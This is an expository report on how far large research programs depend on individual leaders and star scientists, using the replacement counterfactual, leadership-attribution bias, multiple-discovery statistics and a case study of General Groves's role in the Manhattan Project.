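# How much big research programs depend on individual leaders and star scientists

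## What it means for a program to depend on one person

A large research program is an organized effort, usually publicly funded, in which hundreds or thousands of people work for years toward a technical goal such as a weapon, a reactor or a telescope. Histories of these programs often center on one person. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the American atomic bomb project, is the standard example of a leader whom writers call indispensable. Writers give similar treatment to Admiral Hyman Rickover in accounts of the nuclear submarine, and to James Webb, who headed NASA for most of the 1960s, in accounts of the Moon landings. Economists and sociologists have studied the question by measuring what happens to a country, a firm or a laboratory after an important person dies unexpectedly. They find real effects, but smaller ones than a reader of the histories would expect.

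The question matters in practice for small fields such as AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A few people there may hold most of a group's ideas, contacts and funding, so it would be useful to know how much the group would lose if one of them left.

### The individual effect

"She made it happen" can be true of a program's director and still leave open how much the program depended on her. Had she turned the job down, someone else would have taken it. That someone, the person who would actually have held the role or done the work, is the *replacement*. The *individual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with the replacement:

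individual effect = outcome with the person − outcome with the replacement

Suppose a director brings a new reactor into service in six years, and the deputy who would otherwise have had the job would have taken seven. The director's individual effect on the schedule is one year. If the deputy would also have taken six, the director's effect is zero, even though she signed every decision on record.

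Something can cause an outcome without being necessary for it. The philosopher David Lewis long defended the view that an effect would not have happened without its cause. In *Causation As Influence* he conceded that the simplest version of this view fails when two potential causes are present and either would have sufficed, because the effect then depends on neither. He called this redundant causation. A program that either of two people could have run is a similar case. The person who ran it is a cause of its success by any ordinary standard, but the program would have succeeded without her.

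Gautam Mukunda, who studies political and business leadership, defines a leader's impact in nearly the same terms. In a passage quoted by Big Think, he compares what happened with what would have happened under "the most likely alternative leader". Similarly, in baseball, a player's value is the number of games his team wins beyond what it would win with his replacement. Jack Welch, chief executive of General Electric from 1981 to 2001, is an example of how much this comparison can change how we judge a leader. The company's share value rose by 1,155 percent between 1982 and 1997, according to an earlier writer cited in *Taking a Narrative as Social Practice Approach to the Romance of Leadership* (Clifton, 2026). But American share prices rose several-fold in those years, so some of the gain would have come under any chief executive. General Electric was also very good at picking managers,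 so on Mukunda's theory, whoever it picked instead of Welch would probably have done well too.

A leader's individual effect depends on who would otherwise have had the job, so it doesn't measure talent alone. An organization that screens its candidates carefully ends up with several who would do about equally well, so it matters less which one it picks. A mediocre leader can have a large effect if the next in line would have been much worse. The effect can also be negative, but a biographer of a successful program's leader has little reason to consider that possibility.

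Nobody can observe how the program would have gone under a replacement. Writers who call a leader indispensable often assume, without noticing, that nobody else would have done the job. They list what the leader did and imagine the program with none of it done. Evidence about the replacement has to come from sources such as the shortlist for the job, the deputies' records, the work of rival teams, or a comparison across many similar cases.

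### Whether, when and in what form

Whether a program reaches its goal at all can depend on one person, which is what most readers take "indispensable" to mean. The clearest examples come from the arts. *The importance of the individual in history*, an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, points out that without Jane Austen we would probably have no *Pride and Prejudice*, because no other author was likely to produce it. The essay casts doubt on whether the same is true of scientists, because so much modern science is collective that one person's contribution is hard to isolate.

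More often, a person affects *when* a program reaches its goal. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, Pievani presents a skeptic's argument that anesthesia would have arrived anyway, because the time was ripe and someone would have discovered it sooner or later. Pievani thinks people overuse this argument. Even if it is right, each year of delay would have meant another year of operations on conscious patients. And when a program faces a deadline, a war or a race with a rival, a year's delay can amount to failure.

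The person may also determine the form of the result. Britain would have had railways at about the same time without George Stephenson, because other engineers were already building locomotives. But Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, while his rival Isambard Kingdom Brunel preferred about 7 feet, and more than half of the world's track now uses Stephenson's spacing. Similarly, the leader of a research program may choose one reactor design over another or decide which hypothesis to fund first, and such choices can be very expensive to reverse.

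One person can have very different effects on whether a program reaches its goal, when it does so, and what form the result takes. Stephenson had almost no effect on whether Britain got railways, but his effect on their form was large and has lasted two centuries. Historians can argue at length about whether someone was indispensable when one means that the goal would never have been reached without that person and the other means that it would have been reached later.

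### Leaders, star scientists and the moment of loss

In this report, a *leader* is someone with authority over a program's money, people and decisions. A *star scientist* is a researcher in the top few percent of a field by citations, funding or honors, with or without that authority. Some people are both, but leaders and stars are replaced differently. When a leader leaves, somebody fills the vacancy, often within weeks. Nobody is appointed to continue a star's ideas, so the work may be taken up by a rival on another continent, by several people who each do part of it some years later, or by no one. A star's presence also affects the output of other researchers. This effect, called *spillover*, does not show up in a count of the star's own papers.

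Losing a person is also different from never having had one. If a founder recruits forty scientists, wins the funding, chooses the problems and dies in the tenth year, the group keeps the scientists, the money and the half-built apparatus. It loses whatever the founder would have done afterward, and it suffers the disruption of a sudden handover. Without the founder, the group would have avoided that disruption but might not have had the scientists. The loss after a founder's death can therefore be modest even if the founder's effect over the whole career was very large. Most claims in the histories are about never having had the person, while most of the statistical studies measure the effect of losing one.

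### Why histories overstate individuals

Historians usually write about programs that succeeded, and drawing conclusions only from these cases, known as *selection on success*, distorts what they find. Suppose someone studies ten successful programs and finds that eight had a domineering leader. This doesn't show that domineering leaders help, because eight in ten failed programs may have had one too.

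The distortion also inflates the credit due to each leader, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Imagine that programs differ in their results for two unconnected reasons: who leads them, and everything else, which includes the budget, the difficulty of the problem and luck. Imagine further that leaders account for a tenth of the variance, the usual statistical measure of spread. If both influences follow a bell curve, the best estimate of what a leader contributed to a given result is

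expected contribution of the leader = (variance due to leaders ÷ total variance) × distance of the result from the average

Suppose one-tenth of a program's margin over the average is due to its leader. A program that beats the average by 60 points then owes about 6 of them to its leader and 54 to everything else. The leader is probably better than most, but a historian who credits the leader with all 60 points overstates the leader's part by a factor of ten. The one-tenth is only an illustration, and the statistical studies try to estimate the real fraction.

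By the same sum, if that leader starts a new program with fresh luck, the expected result is 6 points above average, not 60. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one, whoever is in charge. It makes new leaders in particular look better than they are, because boards and ministers tend to dismiss leaders after bad years. If a laboratory that publishes ten important papers in a typical year has an unlucky year with six and then gets a new director, it will most likely publish about ten the following year. The new director will appear to have raised output by two-thirds, but may have had no effect on it.

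Knowing how a decision turned out affects how people judge it. Popper (2021), in *Distinctions and Affinities Between Leadership Emergence and Leadership Effectiveness*, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Raanan Lipshitz gave officers four versions of one case. In two the decision-maker obeyed orders and in two he disobeyed, and each choice succeeded once and failed once. The officers thought better of the decision-makers who had succeeded, although the cases were otherwise identical. A biographer who already knows that the rocket flew will find the same bias hard to resist, and will tend to describe a leader's stubbornness as resolve when it would have seemed like rigidity if the rocket had blown up.

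Hindsight also makes possible replacements seem scarcer than they were, because people who could have done the work left little evidence of their ability when someone else did it. *If Not Darwin, Who?*, a 2016 essay in Nautilus, raises this possibility for scientific discoveries, where the obvious substitute for one genius always seems to be another genius. Storytelling adds to the problem. A writer for Good Authority observes that historians and reporters use leaders to give abstract forces a human face, because a compelling narrative needs people. The same writer warns that leaving leaders out can mean missing an important cause.

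James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich named the habit of over-crediting leaders in a 1985 paper, "The Romance of Leadership". Clifton recounts how they used archives to trace interest in leadership through the popular press, doctoral dissertations and business periodicals, and compared it with economic performance. They also ran experiments in which undergraduates read short invented stories about an organization, with outcomes that ranged from good to bad, and rated how far the leader had caused the result. *The Romance Lives On*, by Bligh and Schyns, summarizes three such experiments, in which students tended to hold the leader responsible for extremely good or bad results rather than subordinates or outside conditions, which were equally likely causes.

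Readers of a famous program's history are in a similar situation, since famous programs are by definition extreme results. The experiments do not show that leaders matter little. The invented stories do not establish a true cause, so the students' ratings show where people look for an explanation, not whether they are right to look there. Meindl himself made the mild claim that "it is easier to believe in leadership than to prove it". Undergraduates reading vignettes also differ greatly from historians with an archive, although the 1985 paper directed its criticism at scholars and the media as well. *'No More Heroes'* restates that point against later, gentler readings of the thesis.

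Later work has narrowed the idea. Bligh and Schyns report a 2003 study by Gibson and Schroeder in which observers blamed senior managers more than junior staff for failures but gave them no more credit for successes, so the bias may be stronger in histories of disasters. In a follow-up experiment in 1987, Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet on a firm and varied only the explanation for its performance. Students who were told the reason was leadership rated the firm as more profitable and less risky than those who were told it was the firm's employees, market or regulators. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, in *The Romance of Leadership*, ran four studies, two of them close copies of the original, and did not find this effect. This counts against the claim that crediting a leader makes the same results look better, but they did not retest the 1985 finding about who gets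 the credit.

### What sudden deaths can measure

A researcher might try to avoid these biases by comparing many organizations before and after a change of leader, but leaders rarely change at random. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when a country's growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Growth may therefore be causing the changes of leader, without leaders having any effect on growth.

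The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash, by contrast, has little to do with how the economy or the program is going. Such a death therefore serves as a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one thing more or less at random. Jones and Olken (2005) used this idea to study heads of government in *Do Leaders Matter?*. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they assembled data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 65 died of natural causes in office and 12 in accidents. Economic growth shifted after these deaths, most strongly in autocracies, where a leader faces fewer constraints. Other researchers have since used the deaths of star scientists in the same way. Because somebody takes over after a leader dies, researchers can also observe a replacement instead of having to imagine one.

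A change in output after a leader or star scientist dies does not show that the death caused it, since output might have been rising or falling anyway. Researchers usually address this with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories whose leader died | 20 | 17 |
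| Similar laboratories whose leader lived | 18 | 19 |

The laboratories that lost a leader fell by 3 papers. Over the same years the others rose by 1, presumably because the whole field was growing. The estimated effect of the death is the first change minus the second:

(17 − 20) − (19 − 18) = −3 − 1 = −4

A before-and-after comparison would give −3, without accounting for the growth of the field. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give −2, because this ignores that the bereaved laboratories started 2 papers ahead.

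The estimate of −4 assumes that, without the deaths, the affected laboratories would also have gained one paper and reached 21. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The deaths must also not have affected the comparison group. If the other laboratories hired the dead leaders' staff, part of their gain is a result of the deaths, and −4 overstates the loss. The method would also fail for dismissals, because a laboratory that fires its director after an unlucky year can be expected to rebound more than the comparison laboratories, even without a change of director.

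*Do Leaders Matter?* established, by averaging over many cases, that national leaders affect growth in general. *Leader Value Added* stresses that this finding reveals little about any particular leader's contribution. The same average can arise if many leaders each mattered somewhat, or if a few mattered enormously and many others hardly at all. Estimating how much Groves or Webb mattered still requires working out who was next in line and what that person would have done differently.

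## Whether someone else would have made the discovery

A discoverer's replacement is whoever would have made the discovery next. Sometimes we know who that was, because two or more people working separately made the same discovery at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call these cases *multiple discoveries*, or multiples. Some have concluded from them that science hardly depends on individuals.

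### The argument from multiple discovery

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Several people, working independently, made many of the great discoveries at about the same time.
2. If two people could reach a discovery separately, it was within reach of others with the same knowledge and tools.
3. So if the discoverer had never lived, someone else would have made the discovery before long.

The Psychologist gives the example of the light bulb. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent lamps in 1879, so it seems the lamp would have appeared even if one of them had never been born.

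Researchers have documented many discoveries that more than one person made independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on a single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases for his 1961 paper *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later collected 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) names Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had already independently reached the idea that discoveries do not depend on a single person.

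The third step is harder to defend, because it covers all discoveries, while the lists contain only those with more than one discoverer. Merton's answer was that most *singletons*, discoveries that only one person made, would have been multiples if rivals hadn't stopped working on them once the result was published. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Another of Merton's reasons, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among the more plausible, is that scientists worry a great deal about being first, as if they expect somebody else to make the same discovery.

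Merton did not think this made great scientists dispensable. He described a genius as "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists", meaning that others would have made the same discoveries, but it would have taken many of them. Suppose one physicist makes ten discoveries, each of which a different person would have made five years later. Without her, all ten would still be made, but the delays would add up to fifty years. On this view, a star scientist can greatly speed up discoveries, but almost all of them would eventually be made anyway.

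### What the lists leave out

*How common is independent discovery?*, a research review from New Things Under the Sun, points out that lists of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) show only that independent discovery is possible. To learn how common it is, we would also need to count the discoveries that nobody duplicated, which the compilers of the lists did not try to do. Merton's defense is that someone else would have made those discoveries too if the first discoverer had not got there first. This does not tell us how common independent discovery is, because no list of discoveries could count against it.

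War offers a partial test of whether scientists would make the same discoveries independently, because it keeps rivals from reading each other's results. New Things Under the Sun describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of science during the First World War, when the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended, which is the opposite of what we would expect if scientists were bound to make the same discoveries without contact. However, titles are a crude measure, and the two sides may have had different wartime priorities.

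The Cold War separated researchers for longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work the same review covers, describe a Soviet school of mathematics that formed around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold. American mathematicians did far less in that school's subfields than the size of their community would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. It is less clear how much the lack of Soviet results had held American mathematics back, since its total output and the citations to it changed little when those results arrived.

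Whether someone else would have made a discovery also depends on what counts as the same discovery. Li and colleagues treat two papers as versions of one breakthrough if both displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited them in place of it. By this test, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made one discovery, because both displaced a 1931 paper by the logician Kurt Gödel. They reached equivalent results about the limits of mechanical calculation, but Church used an abstract notation for functions, while Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, which became the standard theoretical model of a computer. Without Turing, the theorem would still have been proved on time, but the machine might have come later or not at all. A looser definition of "same" produces more multiple discoveries, but makes each one weaker evidence that a replacement would have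 produced what the discoverer did.

Li and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest that Church's framework could have dominated and that science would still have advanced.

### How many coincidences luck would produce

Some multiples would occur even if discoveries were a matter of luck. Simonton modeled this with the Poisson distribution, which gives the odds of each possible number of successes when many people try independently and each has a small chance. If μ is the average number of people who make a given discovery, the probability that exactly *k* people make it is

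P(*k*) = μ^*k* × e^(−μ) ÷ *k*!

Take 1,000 discoveries that are within reach in some period, and let μ be 1:

| People who make the discovery | Number of discoveries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 368 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 61 |
| 4 or more | 19 |

The last three rows add up to 264 multiples, by coincidence the length of Merton's list. Yet more than a third of the discoveries within reach go unmade, and just as many have a single discoverer. There are 1,000 successes in all, an average of one per discovery, and 368 of them are the only success for their discovery. So if we remove one discoverer at random, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody else makes that discovery during the period.

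Under the model, every discovery is equally easy to make, which is probably wrong. Li and colleagues compared the model with Merton's list, Simonton's list, a database of protein structures and their own set of breakthroughs. In all four, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than they would be under a Poisson distribution. Some problems evidently attract many researchers. If so, an average rate of duplication is a poor guide to any particular discovery, because many people could have replaced the discoverer in a few cases, but hardly anyone could have in a great many others. Li and colleagues still agree with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable, but the excess of discoveries with many discoverers doesn't establish that, since the data include only discoveries that people did make.

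### How often a rival publishes first

A nearly full count of the work in a field is better evidence than a list. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 63 percent had been scooped at least once, meaning that someone else had published their result first. Only 1.2 percent had been scooped on their current project, so the survey supports Merton less strongly than the 63 percent figure alone would. New Things Under the Sun estimates that the risk per project was about 2.5 percent, assuming the current projects were on average half finished. Over forty projects, a 2.5 percent risk gives a 64 percent chance of being scooped at least once, which is consistent with Hagstrom's 63 percent.

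Structural biology has better records. Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish, so researchers can use the deposits to identify cases where two teams solved the same structure without knowing it. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records for 1999 to 2017 and found independent discovery for 2.9 percent of proteins. Simonton's formula then gives a μ of about 0.06, so when a team solved a structure, there was only about a 6 percent chance that another team was doing the same. The rate for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to 0.02 percent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications. Many duplicate inventions never reach a formal dispute, so the patent figure is best treated as a minimum.

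When teams race to make the same discovery, the losing team's work usually still gets published. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to determine protein structures and found that scooped teams received 21 percent fewer citations. A 2023 version of the paper found that being scooped reduced a team's chance of publishing at all by only 2.6 percent. In these races, another team also had the structure and would very likely have published it if the winners had never existed.

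Duplication in AI research looks rarer still. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It looked for pairs of papers from the same year, with no author in common, that later work built on in similar ways. It adapts a method by Munjung Kim and colleagues that gives each paper one numerical representation for what came before it and another for what came after, as the University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption* explains. Out of 483,809 initial pairs, 162 survived the filters, and only four of those were on the same topic. That is about a tenth of the rate in physics. According to the paper, the rate is low because AI researchers post drafts online at once, so someone who was about to publish the same idea sees the draft, cites it and builds on it. If that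 is right, other researchers may have been close to making many of the same discoveries but changed course when they saw the drafts.

Even so, these rates are hard to square with the claim that someone else is always close behind. New Things Under the Sun works through what they would mean for a discovery whose author gave it up. If the chance that another person publishes it is 2 to 3 percent each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is

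0.98^20 ≈ 67 percent, or 0.97^20 ≈ 54 percent

So the odds are slightly against anyone making the discovery within two decades. This estimate assumes that every idea has the same chance of being discovered and that the chance stays constant, though it could rise as researchers fill neighboring gaps in knowledge, or fall as they move on to other topics. The estimate is also for the average paper, and most papers are minor. According to the review, independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know in advance will be big, and uncommon for the rest. Similarly, in structural biology, more teams compete to study the more promising proteins.

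### Two discoveries and their delays

The structure of DNA was one of those obviously big problems. James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix in *Nature* in April 1953, and a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling began three pages later. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's measurements before they built their model, and her paper lacked the pairing of the chemical bases, which suggests how DNA copies itself. Li and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they say that Franklin and Gosling proposed the double helix independently. But Franklin had most of the structure, and Linus Pauling, who had just published an incorrect model with three strands, was also working on it. A reasonable guess is that without Watson and Crick, the two-stranded helix would have appeared within months and the base pairing within a year or two.

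The delay is much harder to estimate for a discovery that had no rival, since publication normally stops anyone from making it again. The exceptions are published results that others overlooked. In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule worked out a random process to explain why a few genera contain a great many species while most contain only one or two. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, which traces a family of such results, the next person to find the process was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who used it in 1949, 24 years later, to explain the energies of cosmic rays. The mathematics is the same in both cases. When things grow exponentially for random lengths of time, a few end up much larger than the rest.

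Other gaps in the same table are similar. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé's method for calculating whether a family name will die out dates from 1845, and Francis Galton and Henry Watson found it again in 1873. A process that Herbert Simon published in 1955 was rediscovered in 1992. These gaps could understate or overstate the typical wait. The table can't include results that nobody ever found again, so the typical wait may be longer. But some people who could have reinvented Yule's process may have read his paper instead, which would make the gap longer than the delay would have been without it. Still, a yearly chance of 3 percent implies a median wait of about 23 years, so the scooping rates would lead us to expect a gap like Yule's.

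The argument from multiple discovery is persuasive when many capable people are working on an important problem. In that case, the discoverer probably brought the result forward by months or a few years. The argument is much weaker for a problem that few others had noticed, where the discovery could have taken decades longer without that person. Merton warned that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because we rarely know how many people tried the same problem and failed. He wrote that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem to save money, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a time.

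A simple model shows how much the number of researchers matters. Suppose every researcher on a problem is equally able, works independently, and would take 25 years on average to solve it alone, with the same chance of success on any given day. With fifty researchers, the first solution would take six months on average, and losing one researcher would add about four days. With two, it would take twelve and a half years, and losing one would double the wait.

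## Whether the atomic bomb project depended on General Groves

By 1942 dozens of leading physicists in America and Britain were working on nuclear fission, as were others in Germany, so the physics of the bomb was unlikely to depend on one discoverer. When historians call someone indispensable to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, they often mean Groves, its manager.

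Robert Norris's 2002 biography calls Groves "the Manhattan Project's Indispensable Man" in its subtitle. In a chapter on Groves's training at West Point, Norris writes that without Groves the project "might have failed" and that "in any case it would have taken longer". Who deserves the credit is a separate question. Anker (2025), in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer*, argues that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, owes his fame to government publicity, and that the credit should go to Groves.

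### Whether there would have been a bomb at all

Norris himself has come close to giving up the strong claim. In a 2013 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said that Groves "was not unique" and that other Army engineers could have done the job. The Army probably did have other good candidates. Groves's branch, the Army Corps of Engineers, attracted the best graduates of West Point, including 29 of the top 30 in his class. It had only about 600 officers between the wars, and they followed each other's careers closely.

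The Soviet Union also built a bomb without Groves. Stalin ordered a crash program after Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb about four years later, in 1949. The Americans had taken roughly as long. The Soviets had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, and Norris cites estimates that spying saved them 18 months to two years. But the war had devastated their country, so other managers could evidently do the job.

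Groves could still have been indispensable if a poor manager would have lost Washington's support, but other factors could equally be called indispensable. The *Manhattan District History*, compiled by the Army unit that ran the project (Manhattan District, 1947), attributes the project's survival to its high standing with the president, without which it "could not have succeeded". Groves wrote in his memoir that the Allies might not have had the bomb first without a chance meeting in 1939 about uranium from the Belgian Congo (passage reprinted on the blog Isegoria, 2025).

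### The change of command

The weaker claim, that the bomb would have come later without Groves, has better evidence, most of it from the weeks when he took over.

By December 1941 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, had proposed that the Army take charge once full-scale construction began, according to Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. In June 1942 the Army gave the job to Colonel James Marshall, who was running about $250 million of military construction from Syracuse, New York. On June 25 the planners decided to acquire a site in Tennessee for the factories that would make the bomb's fuel. Marshall put off the purchase and asked an engineering firm for a long study of the site, according to *Colonel Nichols comes on board*, a short history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, which now stands there. He showed little interest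 in 1,200 tons of uranium ore that a Belgian mining executive, Edgar Sengier, had already shipped to New York. Marshall also had trouble getting steel and other scarce materials, which often delayed construction, according to *Groves takes command*.

Groves took charge on September 17. The next day he sent Marshall's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, to buy the ore. On September 19 he signed the order to buy the Tennessee site, a purchase that had been pending for 86 days. The same day he visited Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, which decided whose orders American factories filled first. Groves had written a letter for Nelson to sign that gave the project the highest priority rating, AAA. Nelson resisted until Groves threatened to take the matter to President Roosevelt. According to *General Groves takes charge*, another of the Y-12 histories, Groves fixed all the major problems within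 a few days.

However, Marshall had some reason to wait before buying the site. In *Colonel James C. Marshall's Interview*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he told the journalist Stephane Groueff in 1965 that the scientists wanted four different plants in Tennessee, at first about four miles apart and later nine. Marshall was defending his own record 23 years afterward, but the timetable partly supports him. The project did not settle which plants to build until December 1942, and workers broke ground on the first large uranium building on February 1, 1943, more than four months after Groves bought the land. An earlier purchase would have let workers start clearing land and building roads sooner, but they could not have built the factories before they were designed. The 86-day wait therefore probably delayed the bomb by much less than that.

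Groves also had a head start. He had been the Army's deputy chief of construction, and Marshall recalled that Groves became the project's contact in Washington within a week or two of Marshall's own appointment. *Final decisions that led to Y-12* recounts that Groves asked Marshall for weekly reports and urged him to start building. By September Groves knew what he wanted to do. Another officer who had followed the project all summer might have moved nearly as fast.

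### What the priority rating covered

In the 2013 interview, Norris says that from then on Groves had AAA priority for anything he needed. The *Manhattan District History* describes a much narrower priority. The project as a whole received an AA-3 rating in July 1942, under Marshall, the same as other war construction, and kept it for six months after Groves arrived. The rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944, each time because other construction projects were moving up too.

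An authorization dated September 26 gave Groves the power to assign an AAA rating to individual items that the project could not otherwise get in time. By March 1946 the project had used this power for about $77 million of orders, roughly 4 percent of its total cost of about $2 billion.

Marshall could hardly have obtained a better overall rating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for urgent programs such as landing craft and aircraft, and did not allow them for construction projects. An ordinary rating also helped the Army disguise the project as a routine building job.

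Even so, the power to raise the priority of single items was valuable, because one missing machine can hold up a whole plant. In early 1943 the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already carried an AA-1 rating. With an AA-3 rating, the project would have had to wait behind all of them, so it used its new power to raise the order to AAA. No other agency had the same freedom to issue AAA ratings. Over five months from October 1944, the project accounted for 41 percent of all AAA orders by value.

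Another officer might have won the same power, because in June 1942 Roosevelt had approved a report that recommended the highest priority for the most promising plants once their designs were far enough along. But somebody still had to press Nelson for that priority, which Marshall had not done in three months and Groves did on his third day.

### A new man and a new mandate

Marshall had a much weaker position than Groves, even on paper:

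| | Marshall, summer 1942 | Groves, late September 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Colonel | Brigadier general |
| Orders | To run a new engineer district | To take "complete charge of the entire project" |
| Oversight | Several superiors and a committee of scientists | A small committee set up to decide policy |
| Priority | AA-3 | AA-3, with AAA for single items |

Marshall's written orders placed him under General Eugene Reybold, the Chief of Engineers, but his other superiors told him not to let Reybold know what the project was. On his second day he had to ask Reybold for $15 million without explaining why, and Reybold telephoned a colleague to say that he had "a crazy man" at his desk.

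Groves answered to the new Military Policy Committee, which Bush chaired. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, from Manhattan Project Voices, Groves said that his superiors depended on this committee to tell them if the work was going badly. The committee also shared in the largest decisions. At its meeting of December 10, 1942, the Military Policy Committee (1942) decided the size of two uranium plants and agreed to press ahead with plutonium, the other possible bomb fuel. It left Groves to arrange construction of the larger plant.

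These changes all came within about ten days, so it is impossible to say how much of the later speed came from Groves and how much from his new powers. Marshall might have done far better with Groves's orders and rank. But Marshall's superiors had promised him any officer in the Army he wanted, and he was still slow. He did leave Groves a useful staff. According to AIP's *Manhattan Project*, Marshall stayed on as district engineer, and Nichols, whom Marshall had recruited, later held that post.

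### Who would have had the job

Groves's individual effect is the difference between him and the officer the Army would probably have found if he had got the overseas combat posting he was hoping for. Marshall is not the right comparison, because by September Bush and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, had decided that Marshall was too slow and were asking the Army for someone better.

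Bush had thought of General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization and eventually appointed Groves, and Somervell's deputy, General Wilhelm Styer, whom Bush wanted as the Army's main representative. The Y-12 histories name no other candidates. According to a profile from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves suspected that Somervell thought him better for the job than anyone he knew "other than himself". But Somervell was equipping an army of eight million, and Marshall recalled Styer saying he was too busy even to sit on the policy committee, though Styer did eventually join it.

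The most likely replacement for Groves was another colonel of engineers, and Thomas Farrell is a reasonable guess. Farrell had joined the Army's construction office that summer, and according to Marshall, his arrival left Groves without much to do.

Bush did not immediately see that Groves was the man the project needed. After their first meeting, he called the office of the secretary of war to say "we are in the soup". He had expected the new committee to choose the project's head, which would have taken longer than having Somervell appoint Groves directly. If the committee had chosen a capable engineer by October or November, and he had received the same orders and support, the project might have lost a month or two at the start.

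### Decisions another general might not have made

Groves had a larger effect only if he made later decisions that another engineer would have made differently. Norris argues that two or three correct choices could have been luck, but that Groves chose well repeatedly for three years. That is some evidence of good judgment, although it looks stronger than it is because the project is being judged after it succeeded. Groves's scientific advisers also studied the technical questions before he decided them. The project paid for three ways of enriching uranium as well as for plutonium, so it could survive a wrong choice about any one of them.

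Norris also credits Groves with designing and building the plants at the same time, without first testing small pilot plants. He cites calculations that the normal sequence would have delayed plutonium by several years. But the idea of skipping the pilot plants predated Groves's appointment, so anyone appointed in his place would have inherited the same plan. Marshall recalled that on the day he learned of the project, in June 1942, he read the idea in a letter from Bush to Roosevelt.

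DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, deserves part of the credit for another success. In September 1944 the first reactor shut down a few hours after it started because fission was producing xenon, which absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The engineers solved the problem by loading more fuel. They had room for it because DuPont and Groves had insisted on 2,004 fuel tubes, although the reactor was expected to need only 1,500. A different general would still have had DuPont's cautious engineers.

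Groves's personal effect on the project is clearest in early 1945, when he ordered DuPont to produce plutonium faster. The company ran its reactors above 250 megawatts, removed the fuel sooner and let it cool for less time before extracting the plutonium. In the 2013 interview, Norris says that without these steps the plutonium would not have been ready until October or November. The Army tested a plutonium bomb on July 16 and dropped another on Nagasaki on August 9, so the order saved roughly three months.

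Yet the order brought the first atomic explosion forward by only three weeks. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium from Tennessee, and its design was simple enough that the scientists did not think it needed a test. Without the faster work at Hanford, the first explosion would have been at Hiroshima on August 6 instead of the plutonium test in July. The United States would still have had one bomb that August, but no plutonium bomb to use three days later. Groves may also have hurried the uranium plants, but Norris gives no comparable estimate for them.

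### The search for a deputy

In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves described a conversation showing that by late 1944 his superior was calling him irreplaceable (excerpted in Isegoria, 2025).

In December Winston Churchill suggested that Groves come to London to discuss the project's progress. Groves took the request to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who said Groves could not fly there because of the danger. Groves didn't see what difference that made. "You can't be replaced," Stimson told him. Groves pointed out that Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, both flew. Stimson answered that he and Marshall could be replaced. Harvey Bundy asked who would take over if Groves were killed. Groves agreed that this might be a problem, but said it would be theirs and not his.

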